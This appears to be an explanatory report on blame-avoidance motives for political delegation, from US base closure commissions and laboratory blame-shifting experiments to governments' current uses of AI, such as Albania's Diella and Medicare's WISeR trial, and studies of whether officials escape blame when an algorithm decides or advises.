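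The condition leaves out the option of not merging the departments. At a 50% chance of success, the minister loses 3 points on average by ordering the merger and 1 by delegating it, so she should leave the departments alone if she loses nothing by doing so. At 80%, she gains 2.4 points by ordering it and 0.8 by delegating it. Delegation isn't the best of the three options in either case. It can be the best if the hospitals are running out of doctors and she has to do something, or if she can shed most of the blame while keeping most of the credit. Weaver (2013) reached a compatible conclusion in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, that a constant exchange of negative messages tends to produce stalemate in American politics.

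### Motives that have nothing to do with blame

Politicians may also delegate because someone else knows more. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued that legislators weigh the trouble of working out a policy in committee against the risk that a better-informed agency will pursue its own aims. If so, legislators would delegate more in technically complex fields and to an executive that shares their goals. Epstein and O'Halloran studied 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992 and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. This is some evidence against the blame motive, because a president from the other party ought to be an ideal person to blame.

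Majone argues that politicians delegate to make their commitments credible. A telephone company will not lay cables if it expects the next minister to force its prices down afterwards. A minister who wants the investment can give the power over prices to a regulator whom neither she nor her successor can overrule. If this is the motive, the regulator should be truly independent. A minister who keeps control behind the scenes, like Burnham's finance minister, may escape blame but would not convince an investor.

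Terry Moe, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that governments also delegate to protect policies from their successors. A party that expects to lose office can place its policy in an agency and set procedures that the next government will struggle to change. Parties have less reason to do this when they expect to stay in power, so delegation should become more common when an incumbent fears defeat. Politicians trying to avoid blame would also delegate more at such times, so the timing of delegation is poor evidence for either motive.

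*Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) assumes that politicians want to be re-elected and to enjoy the benefits of office. Such politicians keep control of redistribution that helps them build a coalition of supporters, and of policies that bring in campaign contributions. They prefer to delegate risky policies, because whoever takes over the decision also takes on the risk and the blame. For example, an incumbent who is well ahead gains little from a lucky result but could lose office through an unlucky one.

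The tasks politicians delegate are generally not the ones society would benefit most from delegating. Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* finds that an independent official is the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, but that the case for delegating redistribution is ambiguous. The politician in the model prefers to keep redistribution whether or not delegating it would be better for society. Both results are theoretical, and the base closures below show that politicians can give up at least one kind of redistribution.

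### The American base closure commissions

Closing a military base badly hurts one town, while taxpayers across the country share the savings. A 1977 law required the US Defense Department to notify Congress and study the effects before closing a large base, and the department closed hardly any over the next decade. Members of Congress who agreed that the country had too many bases still fought to keep their local base open.

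Congress got round this by authorising an independent commission, first in 1988 and then under a revised law in 1990, in a process known as Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC). Under the 1990 law, the Secretary of Defense published criteria and drew up a list of bases to close or shrink. The commission toured the bases, held long public hearings and wrote its own list (Roll Call, *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure*, 2014). The president could forward the list to Congress or return it to the commission, but could not remove a base from it.

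Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution, or the closures went ahead. The department had to begin them within two years and finish within about six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*. Because the president had already approved the list and could veto a joint resolution, opponents would in practice have needed two-thirds of both houses to reject it.

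The United States held five rounds of military base closures, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and Congress never rejected a list of proposed closures. Officials estimated that the rounds together saved $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call.

The voting procedure shows the blame motive most clearly. Members made closure the default, so nobody had to vote for it, although a single required vote to approve the list, with no amendments, would also have stopped them from trading favours. They also protected their own chance to vote against closure. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2005 that the law set deadlines for the committee handling a resolution of disapproval, and took the resolution away from a committee that failed to report it. A member with a base on the list could protest at the hearings and vote to reject the list, even if the vote failed. In 2005 the House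 defeated the resolution by 324 votes to 85.

Other motives explain other parts of the design. The need for expertise explains little, since the department already had it and supplied the first list. The need for commitment explains the all-or-nothing rule, because members might accept a loss at home if they knew nobody else could escape. The Congressional Research Service also describes the process as a compromise between Congress and the president. Members had reason to worry that an administration would close bases in its opponents' districts, and an independent commission made that harder.

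Then Congress stopped agreeing to new rounds. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* records that the department formally requested one for 2015, but Congress did not authorise it. Requests over the next few years failed too. Members have kept defending local sites since. *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (Kime, 2026) reported in June that a House draft of the annual defence bill would block and reverse cuts at 41 military health facilities. In August the department instead asked Congress for wide authority to sell and lease back military property, with 14 days' notice to the defence committees before each sale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*.

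If the commission had fully protected members from blame, they should have welcomed another round. It would have saved money, and anyone who lost a base could have voted against the list. Their refusals suggest that the protection was only partial and that they preferred to close nothing, an option missing from the minister's calculation. In the early 1990s, the end of the Cold War and large budget deficits had made that option hard to sustain. By 2015 it was easier for members, though it still cost the Pentagon money. They also had a respectable reason to refuse, because the 2005 round had cost far more up front than planned.

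### Punishment after delegation in the laboratory

Politicians rarely admit that they delegate to avoid blame, but businesses are more open about it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes a consultancy that advertised interim executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start "untainted". Bartling and Fischbacher ran an experiment with students in Zurich to measure this motive.

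Each group had four players and 20 points to divide, with each point worth three Swiss francs. The first player, called the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or take 9 and give 9 to the second player, leaving 1 each for the other two, the receivers. In some sessions the dictator could also let the second player, the delegate, make the choice. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points in total from the other players.

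The table shows the average punishment after an unfair division. The first two rows come from a session with 144 students. The third comes from a separate session with 132 students, in which the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die.

| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
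| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed more than two-thirds of the dictator's punishment. Delegating to a die removed less, measured against the 4.64 points that dictators in that session lost when they chose unfairly themselves. Experiments with machines can test whether people treat software more like the delegate or the die.

Dictators also behaved as though they expected this. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, against 17% when they could not. Each condition had only about 35 dictators, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the possibility of punishment differed between the conditions, so this is better evidence of motive than any record of what politicians have done. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points against 4.80 for a fair division and 4.73 for an unfair one.

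Receivers did not see through the trick with practice. In a version with ten rounds, they kept punishing mainly the delegate, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second. However, the groups changed every round, so receivers had no chance to recognise a dictator who always delegated, whereas voters can remember a minister who does.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the chance of the bad outcome. Based on how often players made each choice, that chance was about 39% before anyone moved and 40% once the dictator had delegated. The delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%, so the delegate carried nearly all the responsibility. On this account, a minister who appoints a commissioner known to favour closures should keep much of the blame, because the appointment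 makes closures likely.

Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that delegating can shift blame even to someone who cannot prevent an unfair result. Dictators in their experiment could delegate to an intermediary who had only unfair options to choose from. Receivers punished those dictators less than the ones who had acted directly, and they punished the intermediary more. The intermediary did need to have some kind of choice, because one who could only start a random draw did not attract the extra punishment.

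Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. *Shifting blame?*, by Garofalo and Rott, reports an experiment in which either the decision maker or a spokesperson told receivers about an unfair division. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news, because of how spokespeople worded it.

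The condition also depends on credit, which researchers have studied much less. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the Zurich game online with American students, but let receivers add points instead of removing them. Dictators who chose the fair division themselves received 3.24 points on average, while those whose delegate chose it received 2.13.

The two experiments show that delegation reduces both blame and credit, but they don't establish which it reduces more. Blame fell by about 70%, and credit, before any adjustment, by only a third. But receivers in the credit experiment also gave points to people who had done nothing or had been unfair, perhaps because they gave up nothing by doing so. Argenton and colleagues suggest treating about 1.91 points as a baseline that people received regardless of what they did. Measured from that baseline, the dictator's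 credit fell from 1.33 to 0.22 points, a loss of more than 80%.

### Blame for potholes and contractors

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, tested the idea on a more ordinary matter, street maintenance. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of dangerously damaged streets in an imaginary town. Participants rated the streets at about 9 out of 100. Each then read one of four descriptions of the service, supposedly from the council's website, and rated from 0 to 100 how far local politicians were to blame.

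Blame averaged 80.6 among people told that politicians managed the repairs, 76.4 among those told that a unit inside the council did, and 77.9 among those told that a private company did. It averaged 75.4 among people told nothing about who managed them. Delegating to the council unit rather than leaving the repairs with politicians therefore reduced blame by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The reduction for the private company was too small to distinguish from chance.

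James and colleagues conclude that delegating to public managers protects politicians from blame and contracting out does not. The evidence for that contrast is weak because, as they acknowledge in a note, the difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant. The evidence better supports the reading that politicians attract more blame when they claim to run a service that then fails. Telling people that a service had been delegated didn't reduce blame compared with telling them nothing. A council leader whose voters don't know who fills the potholes therefore gains nothing by explaining that a manager does it.

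Later work has made the result for contractors less certain. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in a Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time contracting out did reduce blame, though shifts in blame were typically smaller in East Asia. But *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government*, another survey experiment, found that people were more likely to blame local government for a contractor's failures than to praise it for a contractor's successes. A mayor in that position would get more blame than credit, which is the reverse of what the condition requires.

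*Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation* examined media coverage of contested European Union policies during the financial and migration crises. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when the body they had delegated to was independent of them. If that holds generally, a politician may have to give up real control to escape blame. Burnham's finance minister would then find it harder to keep control and avoid blame than the laboratory experiments with powerless intermediaries suggest.

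### Where the blame motive fits and where it doesn't

Parties sometimes hand whole ministries to outside experts. Emanuele, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Going Technocratic?*, linked the appointment of technocratic ministers in Western Europe to electoral instability, and argued that parties use these ministers to dilute their responsibility for governing. This would explain the link, since a party that expects voters to punish it has more to gain from sharing responsibility. But unstable elections also produce parliaments in which no party will accept another's candidate for finance minister, and an outside economist may be the only person they can agree on. The blame explanation would be stronger if parties also brought in outsiders just before painful cuts when voters' loyalties were stable.

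Avoiding blame is most convincing as a motive for delegating a decision when people will notice what they lose and politicians can't put the decision off. Base closures met both conditions in the early 1990s, but politicians could later put them off. Pension cuts during the euro crisis also met both conditions. In 1986, the economist Roland Vaubel argued, in a passage Bartling and Fischbacher quote, that governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat for conditions they want to impose anyway. Alonso's point that southern European governments had more autonomy than they admitted is consistent with this, although the lenders' pressure was real.

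Where politicians accept a lasting loss of control, as with an independent central bank, the wish to make a credible commitment explains more than the wish to avoid blame. A government that only wanted someone to blame for high interest rates would not need to give the governor a fixed term. Expertise is usually enough to explain why politicians delegate technical standards, which few voters notice until something goes wrong. Politicians also tend to keep decisions that hand out benefits, as Alesina and Tabellini predict. Base closures complicate this prediction more than they contradict it, because "redistribution" includes both giving benefits and taking them away. A member of Congress will gladly announce a new base but would rather have a commission close an old one.

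Delegation spared dictators in the Zurich laboratory more than two-thirds of their punishment, but it spared the Normaltown politicians in the survey only about a twentieth of their blame. The students in the laboratory saw every move in a game with only one decision. Voters looking at a broken road may not care who managed the repairs, and in a real town an opposition candidate would remind them who appointed the manager. A drop in blame of four points on a 100-point scale is a small gain for giving up a decision, but a politician in a marginal seat may still think it worthwhile.

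## Which public decisions have governments handed to AI systems so far?

As of December 2026, none of the governments described here has given an AI system power over a contested decision comparable to what Congress gave its base closure commission. The closures on an approved list went ahead unless Congress voted them down. These governments use AI to read, sort, draft and check, and people remain legally responsible for the result. Albania's prime minister promised to go much further in September 2025, saying that an AI "minister" would award public contracts. Fourteen months later, his government was only about to start building the system that would involve AI in those contracts.

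The table sorts eight uses by task and by the system's role. "Announced" means a government has promised the use, "piloted" means it has tried the use on a limited scale, and "routine" means the use is part of ordinary work. The dates are those of the latest evidence, so a pilot from 2025 may since have grown or ended.

| Use | Task | System's role | Who holds formal authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
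| Albania: issuing certificates to citizens | Administration | Decides, by copying from official registers | The public bodies that keep the registers | Routine (November 2026) |
| Albania: public tenders | Administration | Would draft and recommend | The state's central purchasing body and other public buyers | Announced (November 2026) |
| Albania: matching national law to EU law | Policy design | Drafts | Government and parliament | In use, according to the prime minister (undated) |
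| United States: reviewing requests for treatment under Medicare | Administration | Recommends | The federal Medicare agency | Piloted (January 2026) |
| United States: finding regulations to repeal | Policy design | Advises | The heads of federal agencies | Piloted (July 2025) |
| United States: writing transport regulations | Policy design | Drafts | The Department of Transportation | Piloted (January 2026) |
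| United Arab Emirates: proposing and drafting changes to laws | Policy design | Would advise and draft | The country's rulers and cabinet | Announced (April 2025) |
| United Kingdom: sorting replies to public consultations | Policy design | Advises | Ministers | Piloted (May 2025) |

### Albania's promise of an AI minister

Albania's AI minister, Diella, began as an unnamed virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians use most government services. Enio Kaso, the director of AI at the National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, described its origins in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). The agency added the assistant to the site in late December 2023. It was based on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work. From April 2025, people could ask it for a family or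 marriage certificate and receive one with a digital seal within seconds.

In September 2025 Edi Rama, about to begin his fourth term as prime minister, announced that Diella would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, it would manage and award all public tenders and make Albania's tenders "100% free of corruption". Procurement had long produced scandals that slowed Albania's progress towards joining the European Union, which Rama hopes to achieve by 2030. The government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have or how it would stop anyone from manipulating the system.

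Members of parliament shouted at Rama when he presented the new cabinet. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* records that the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional". The legal objection was that the constitution assumes a minister is a person who can answer for their actions. Jasperse (2025), in *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*, made the same argument and added that the government had disclosed nothing about the system's training data, criteria or performance. A company that lost a contract would therefore have had no way to find out why.

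The government replied with a three-minute address by Diella's avatar, an on-screen woman in traditional dress, arguing that the constitution refers to duties, accountability and service, not "flesh or blood". This doesn't answer the objection, because parliament can question a human minister and vote her out, and she has a career to lose. The only equivalent for a chatbot is switching it off, which only the people who run it can do.

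Diella's appointment changed less in law than the debate about it suggested. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, which left the powers, and accountability for their use, with an elected politician.

### What officials said Diella would do

By October 2025, Kaso was describing a more modest role for Diella than Rama had promised. He said the agency planned to use AI at four steps of a tender, including drafting the terms of reference (the description of what the state wants to buy), setting the criteria that bidders must meet, and estimating the highest price the state should pay. On his account, an official would still make the decisions, and responsibility would remain with the human "who accepts whatever Diella is suggesting".

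Drafting can still determine much of the outcome. Suppose a town wants a bridge, and the system proposes that bidders must have built three long bridges in the past five years, at a maximum price of €4 million. An official approves the terms, and only two companies in the country qualify. The committee that picks the winner can choose freely between them, but the terms have already excluded everyone else. An official who understood bridges might have asked for a looser rule. Kaso presumably meant that whoever approves a suggestion must answer for it, but his wording also fits an official who approves every suggestion.

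People who design or run such a system could also use it to favour a company, so the record of the agency behind Diella matters. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, relaying a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, states that the agency was under investigation over manipulated tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The investigation does not prove the agency guilty or show that anyone tampered with Diella. But it weakens the case for Diella as a cure for corruption, because that case depends on trusting the people who build and run it.

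### How the date for AI procurement slipped

In October 2025 Rama was aiming for an AI procurement system in 2026, according to Periskopi's *Rama* (2025). By 30 March 2026 the target had moved, and NOA's *Anëtarësimi in BE/ Rama* (2026) quotes him as saying that Albania should have the process complete in 2027.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave a similar date. She said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of "next year", according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated release from the Media and Information Agency, the government's press office. She spoke at the signing of an agreement under which UNOPS, the United Nations' procurement agency, would support the state's central purchasing body for six months. Rama said in a speech on 17 November 2026 that UNOPS was assisting that body. If he meant the same agreement, she probably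 spoke between May and November 2026 and was referring to the autumn of 2027. The responsible minister was still describing AI in procurement as a goal months after the announcement that Diella would award every tender.

In a 7 October Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, however, the same minister said AI use in procurement would begin "within autumn", which sounds like 2026. She may have meant a first, limited use, or the headline may have dropped the year.

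Rama's remarks the following month fit the later date better. He presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, the date of Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). In the speech, which the government published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that Albania was now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. According to the official summary, technology would support every stage, but humans would still make the decisions. Rama has attributed part of the delay to the 450 pages of technical specifications that local experts had to write, which then went to the World Bank for approval, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*.

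The plan is still ambitious. Companies would no longer have to collect documents before bidding, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on each company. Rama also said that technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids would all be under Diella's "supervision". He didn't explain how this fits with human decision-making. If the system flags an evaluation committee's preferred bid as suspicious, the committee might be free to ignore the warning, or it might have to justify its choice to an auditor. Diella would have far more authority in practice if the committee had to justify its choice, even though the committee would sign the contract either way.

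At the same event, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to what the government had said at first, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. This improves accountability, since a losing bidder with the full file can challenge an award in a way that a bidder with only a score cannot.

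By then Diella had a record of issuing documents, but not of handling procurement. According to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a video for the launch credited it with more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents issued, and presented procurement as a task still ahead. Issuing a certificate is a fully automated decision, because no official looks at the request, but it involves almost no judgement. A marriage certificate, for example, depends on whether the register shows that two people are married.

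### Who took over Albania's tenders

Formal authority over Albanian procurement moved during this period from ministries to an appointed body of people. According to a statement by the Albanian Government, it took procurement away from ministries and the main agencies and gave it to the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised state body. Rama said that ministries and ministers no longer had anything to do with tenders, although local governments could choose whether to use the Operator.

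This is institutional depoliticisation of the kind that Flinders and Buller described, and it didn't need AI. A voter who blames a minister for a bad contract can now be told that the minister had no part in it, even if Diella never evaluates a bid. The change may also do more to reduce corruption than the software will. By Rama's figures, contracts that the state negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, before AI had any role in awarding contracts.

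### AI in policy design

Albania also uses AI to design policy, which has attracted much less attention than Diella. A country that wants to join the EU must align its laws with a very large body of European legislation. JavaNews' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that Rama told the Paris Peace Forum that Croatia had needed seven years and an army of translators, drafters and lawyers for this, and that Albania was doing it much faster with AI. He also pointed out that the EU sets these rules, not Albania. Albanian voters had little choice over the content of the rules before AI arrived, so in this case AI speeds up compliance with an existing constraint.

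The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and a system that would link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said it would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The plan is evidence that a government can want AI to draft its laws, but it cannot show how this would affect elections, because the country is not a democracy and its partly elected national council mainly advises.

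In July 2025, The Washington Post reported that the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office created by President Trump, had an AI tool meant to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that no law required. An internal presentation estimated that half of the 200,000 could be eliminated. The housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A White House spokesman said the administration had not approved any single plan.

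ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on a draft aviation rule. Officials told staff that Gemini could produce in minutes a draft that normally takes months. American law still requires an agency to publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and give reasons that can hold up in court. But an agency may find it harder to explain a rule in reply to thousands of comments if none of its staff wrote the text.

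The British government has tried AI at an earlier stage of policymaking. In May 2025 it announced that a tool called Consult had sorted replies to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The tool identified themes in the answers from more than 2,000 people and assigned each answer to a theme. According to the government, officials who did the same work reached nearly identical results. This comparison makes the evidence better than what most of these projects offer. But one consultation on a fairly narrow subject does not establish how the tool would handle a long and angry argument on a subject such as assisted dying, where an unusual reply may matter more than a common theme.

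### AI in decisions about medical treatment

Of these cases, a wrong answer could harm someone most directly in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatment without prior approval. In January 2026, the agency that runs it began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Under the trial, private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

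The agency's rules require a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse coverage, but not to approve it, so software could settle approvals. Automating approvals is sensible from the patient's point of view, since an approval lets the treatment go ahead. Medicare's coverage rules haven't changed, so the companies are supposed to apply the same standard as before.

The payment arrangement is more worrying, because companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they block treatment it considers inappropriate. A clinician who works for such a company has reason to agree when the software recommends refusal, so requiring a clinician's signature doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. To test whether clinicians judge independently, one would need to know how often they overruled the software and how often patients won appeals, as well as the refusal rates.

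### The reasons governments gave

Albania's stated reasons for the project changed over time. In September 2025 Rama stressed corruption and neutrality, and MIR Online quotes the claim that Diella "never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests". Ibrahimaj later spoke of automation, lower costs and transparency, and in a November 2026 speech Rama promised companies more speed and less bureaucracy. Rama has also described AI as a blessing for countries with few resources, because it lets them do things they otherwise couldn't. The government's statement on the Central Purchasing Operator instead attributes many procurement failures to a lack of expertise, not to corruption.

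Elsewhere the official reasons are mostly about time and money. The British government estimated that analysing consultations takes officials about 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million. Speed was also the main argument in the Emirates and at the US Department of Transportation. DOGE's tool served the administration's existing policy of cutting regulation. The Medicare trial is meant to reduce waste and fraud.

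How much more governments could delegate to AI depends partly on what the systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete technical tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, unaided, about half the time. Most benefit claims and many consultation summaries take an official far less time than that. But that success rate is too low for settling claims, and a test with clear right answers is a poor guide to how well a system would do work such as deciding what eligibility rule would be fair.

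### Legal authority and the work behind decisions

No government in these cases gave an AI system the legal right to make a contested decision. Even Diella's appointment left that right with people. The systems' drafts and recommendations normally have no effect until someone adopts them. The exceptions are small or favourable to the citizen, such as issuing an Albanian marriage certificate and perhaps approving a Medicare treatment.

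However, AI systems now do some of the reading, sorting and drafting through which officials used to learn about a subject. No law has handed power to AI, but that is weak evidence that officials have kept real authority, because Greece's parliament also kept its formal authority in 2015. Better evidence would be how often officials rewrite an AI draft or reject a recommendation, and whether they do so less as they get used to the system. Britain's comparison of Consult with its own officials is a start, but it measured agreement before anyone had come to depend on the tool.

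## Do politicians escape blame when a machine makes the decision?

In the Zurich experiment, dictators who let another person make the unfair choice escaped most of their punishment, while those who left the choice to a die escaped less of it. Government software is like the human delegate in that it applies rules somebody chose, but like the die in that it has no job to lose and can't be shamed. The Zurich results therefore don't show how much blame a minister would avoid by using it.

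Whether politicians get less blame when a machine fails is a separate question from whether they delegate to avoid blame. One minister may buy software to clear a backlog and find, when it fails, that voters blame the software. Another may buy it to avoid blame and be blamed anyway. Experiments can show whether delegating reduces blame, but showing that a politician delegated for that reason takes evidence of what she knew and chose before anything went wrong.

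### A laboratory game with an algorithm as the delegate

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) report the closest machine version of the Zurich game. They gave 149 people at a German university ten logic puzzles to solve in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count. The substitute was another person in the session for about half the participants, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the session did.

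The experiment then picked one puzzle at random. If the answer that counted was right, a third participant received extra money, and if it was wrong, he did not. He could also raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. He set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred. These were the average adjustments:

| Whose answer counted | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
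|---|---|---|
| The decider's own, with a human substitute available | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| The human substitute's | +20.94 | +8.26 |
| The decider's own, with the algorithm available | +23.78 | +8.53 |
| The algorithm's | +27.00 | +12.96 |

All the averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. After a wrong answer, people who had used the algorithm received 4.43 units (44 cents) more than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). People who had used a human substitute received only 0.97 units more than those who had relied on themselves, which was not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

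The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The paper reports no direct test of whether using the algorithm brought a larger gain than using a person, and finding that one gain was significant and the other was not does not establish that the two differed. Using the algorithm also brought 3.22 units more after a right answer, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.106) but was close in size to the gain after a wrong answer. The participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result.

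If the result holds, politicians have a reason to delegate to machines, because these participants avoided some blame and lost no credit. By contrast, in Argenton and colleagues' experiment, dictators who delegated a fair choice to a person lost a good deal of credit.

But the participants didn't clearly take advantage of this lighter punishment. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did (41 of 73), compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person (35 of 76), a difference that could easily be chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves. Feier and colleagues infer that participants did not anticipate being punished less. But with so few people, the data are compatible with anything from about 6 points less delegation to the algorithm to 26 points more. Each participant also decided only once. Dictators in the repeated Zurich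 game delegated more with practice, and politicians might likewise learn to delegate by watching a colleague survive a software failure.

### An algorithm's advice to a judge

Officials more often take advice from software than hand it a whole decision. American researchers ran two survey experiments to test whether such advice protects officials from blame, and registered their hypotheses before they looked at the data. The first experiment used two national samples totaling about 2,800 people.

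All respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, he has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge.

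On a 100-point scale, respondents gave the judge about 9 points more blame when he followed the algorithm than when he decided alone, and about 6 points more when he rejected its advice. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad recommendation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

These effects are small, and they made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge, as citizens do in many American states. The second experiment, with 1,423 people in 2022, found effects in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from zero. The results are fairly good evidence that following an algorithm gives a judge little protection, but weaker evidence that it makes his position worse, partly because the version without advice was also worded differently from the others.

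Legal scholars also worried that officials would feel forced to follow algorithms because a mistake would look worse if they had gone against the software's advice. On average, respondents blamed the judge about equally whether he had followed the advice or rejected it. But when he rejected it, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed him about a third more than those who trusted experts least. A judge whose voters mostly trust experts may have some reason to follow the software's advice.

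The second experiment also asked whose judgement the decision should have reflected. People who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say he should have relied more on himself, and people who said so blamed him more. The researchers estimate that this sense of abdication explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but that is only 1.7 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.0). It is also uncertain which judgement came first, since respondents might have blamed the judge for the death and then decided he should have relied more on himself.

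### Why a machine might protect a delegator and not a judge

The participants in the German game gave up more control than the judge did. Once they had delegated, their own answers no longer counted and they could not check the algorithm's. The judge kept the decision and could have rejected the advice, and his job is to exercise judgement. Blaming him for missing a mistake is therefore consistent with excusing participants who had no chance to catch one.

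A council that fines drivers automatically is closer to the German game, while a minister who signs a deportation order on a system's recommendation is closer to the judge. Much of the AI that governments use today advises or drafts, so the judge's case is usually the better guide. The two findings may not conflict at all, because the German result only just reached statistical significance and could be due to chance.

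Newer experiments support parts of this explanation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about computer hacking in which either a human or an AI system gave instructions and the other carried them out. When the two shared control, participants put more blame on whichever had done the hacking. By that logic, software that sends out refusals should draw more blame away from a minister than software that only recommends them.

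But advice from AI seems to shift slightly less responsibility than advice from a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that when someone followed selfish advice, respondents gave a human adviser a responsibility score of 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. They did not punish the person any less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

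In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human *more* responsible for a morally bad outcome when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The proposed explanation is that people think software lacks autonomy, so they see the human as the only team member who could have acted differently. A minister who works with an AI system might therefore look more responsible than one who works with a civil servant.

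### Blame on governments that use AI

Two studies measured blame of public bodies directly, and their results conflict. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a pre-registered experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped to make it.

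The type of failure might explain the difference. People may expect an organisation to prevent discrimination however it makes its decisions, but blame the software for an ordinary error. The two countries also differ in their politics and perhaps in their citizens' attitudes to AI. Researchers would need to run the same scenario in both countries to tell which difference matters. The Dutch result is the better guide to whether elected politicians escape blame, because it comes from a democracy and from the larger sample.

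Dutch respondents also assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had used an outside developer's. A minister who buys a system from a company may therefore be blamed less because the company built it, even if using a machine does not itself reduce blame. Walker and colleagues likewise found that contracting out reduced blame when no machine was involved. If a minister is blamed less when a bought-in system fails, that alone would not show that people were blaming AI.

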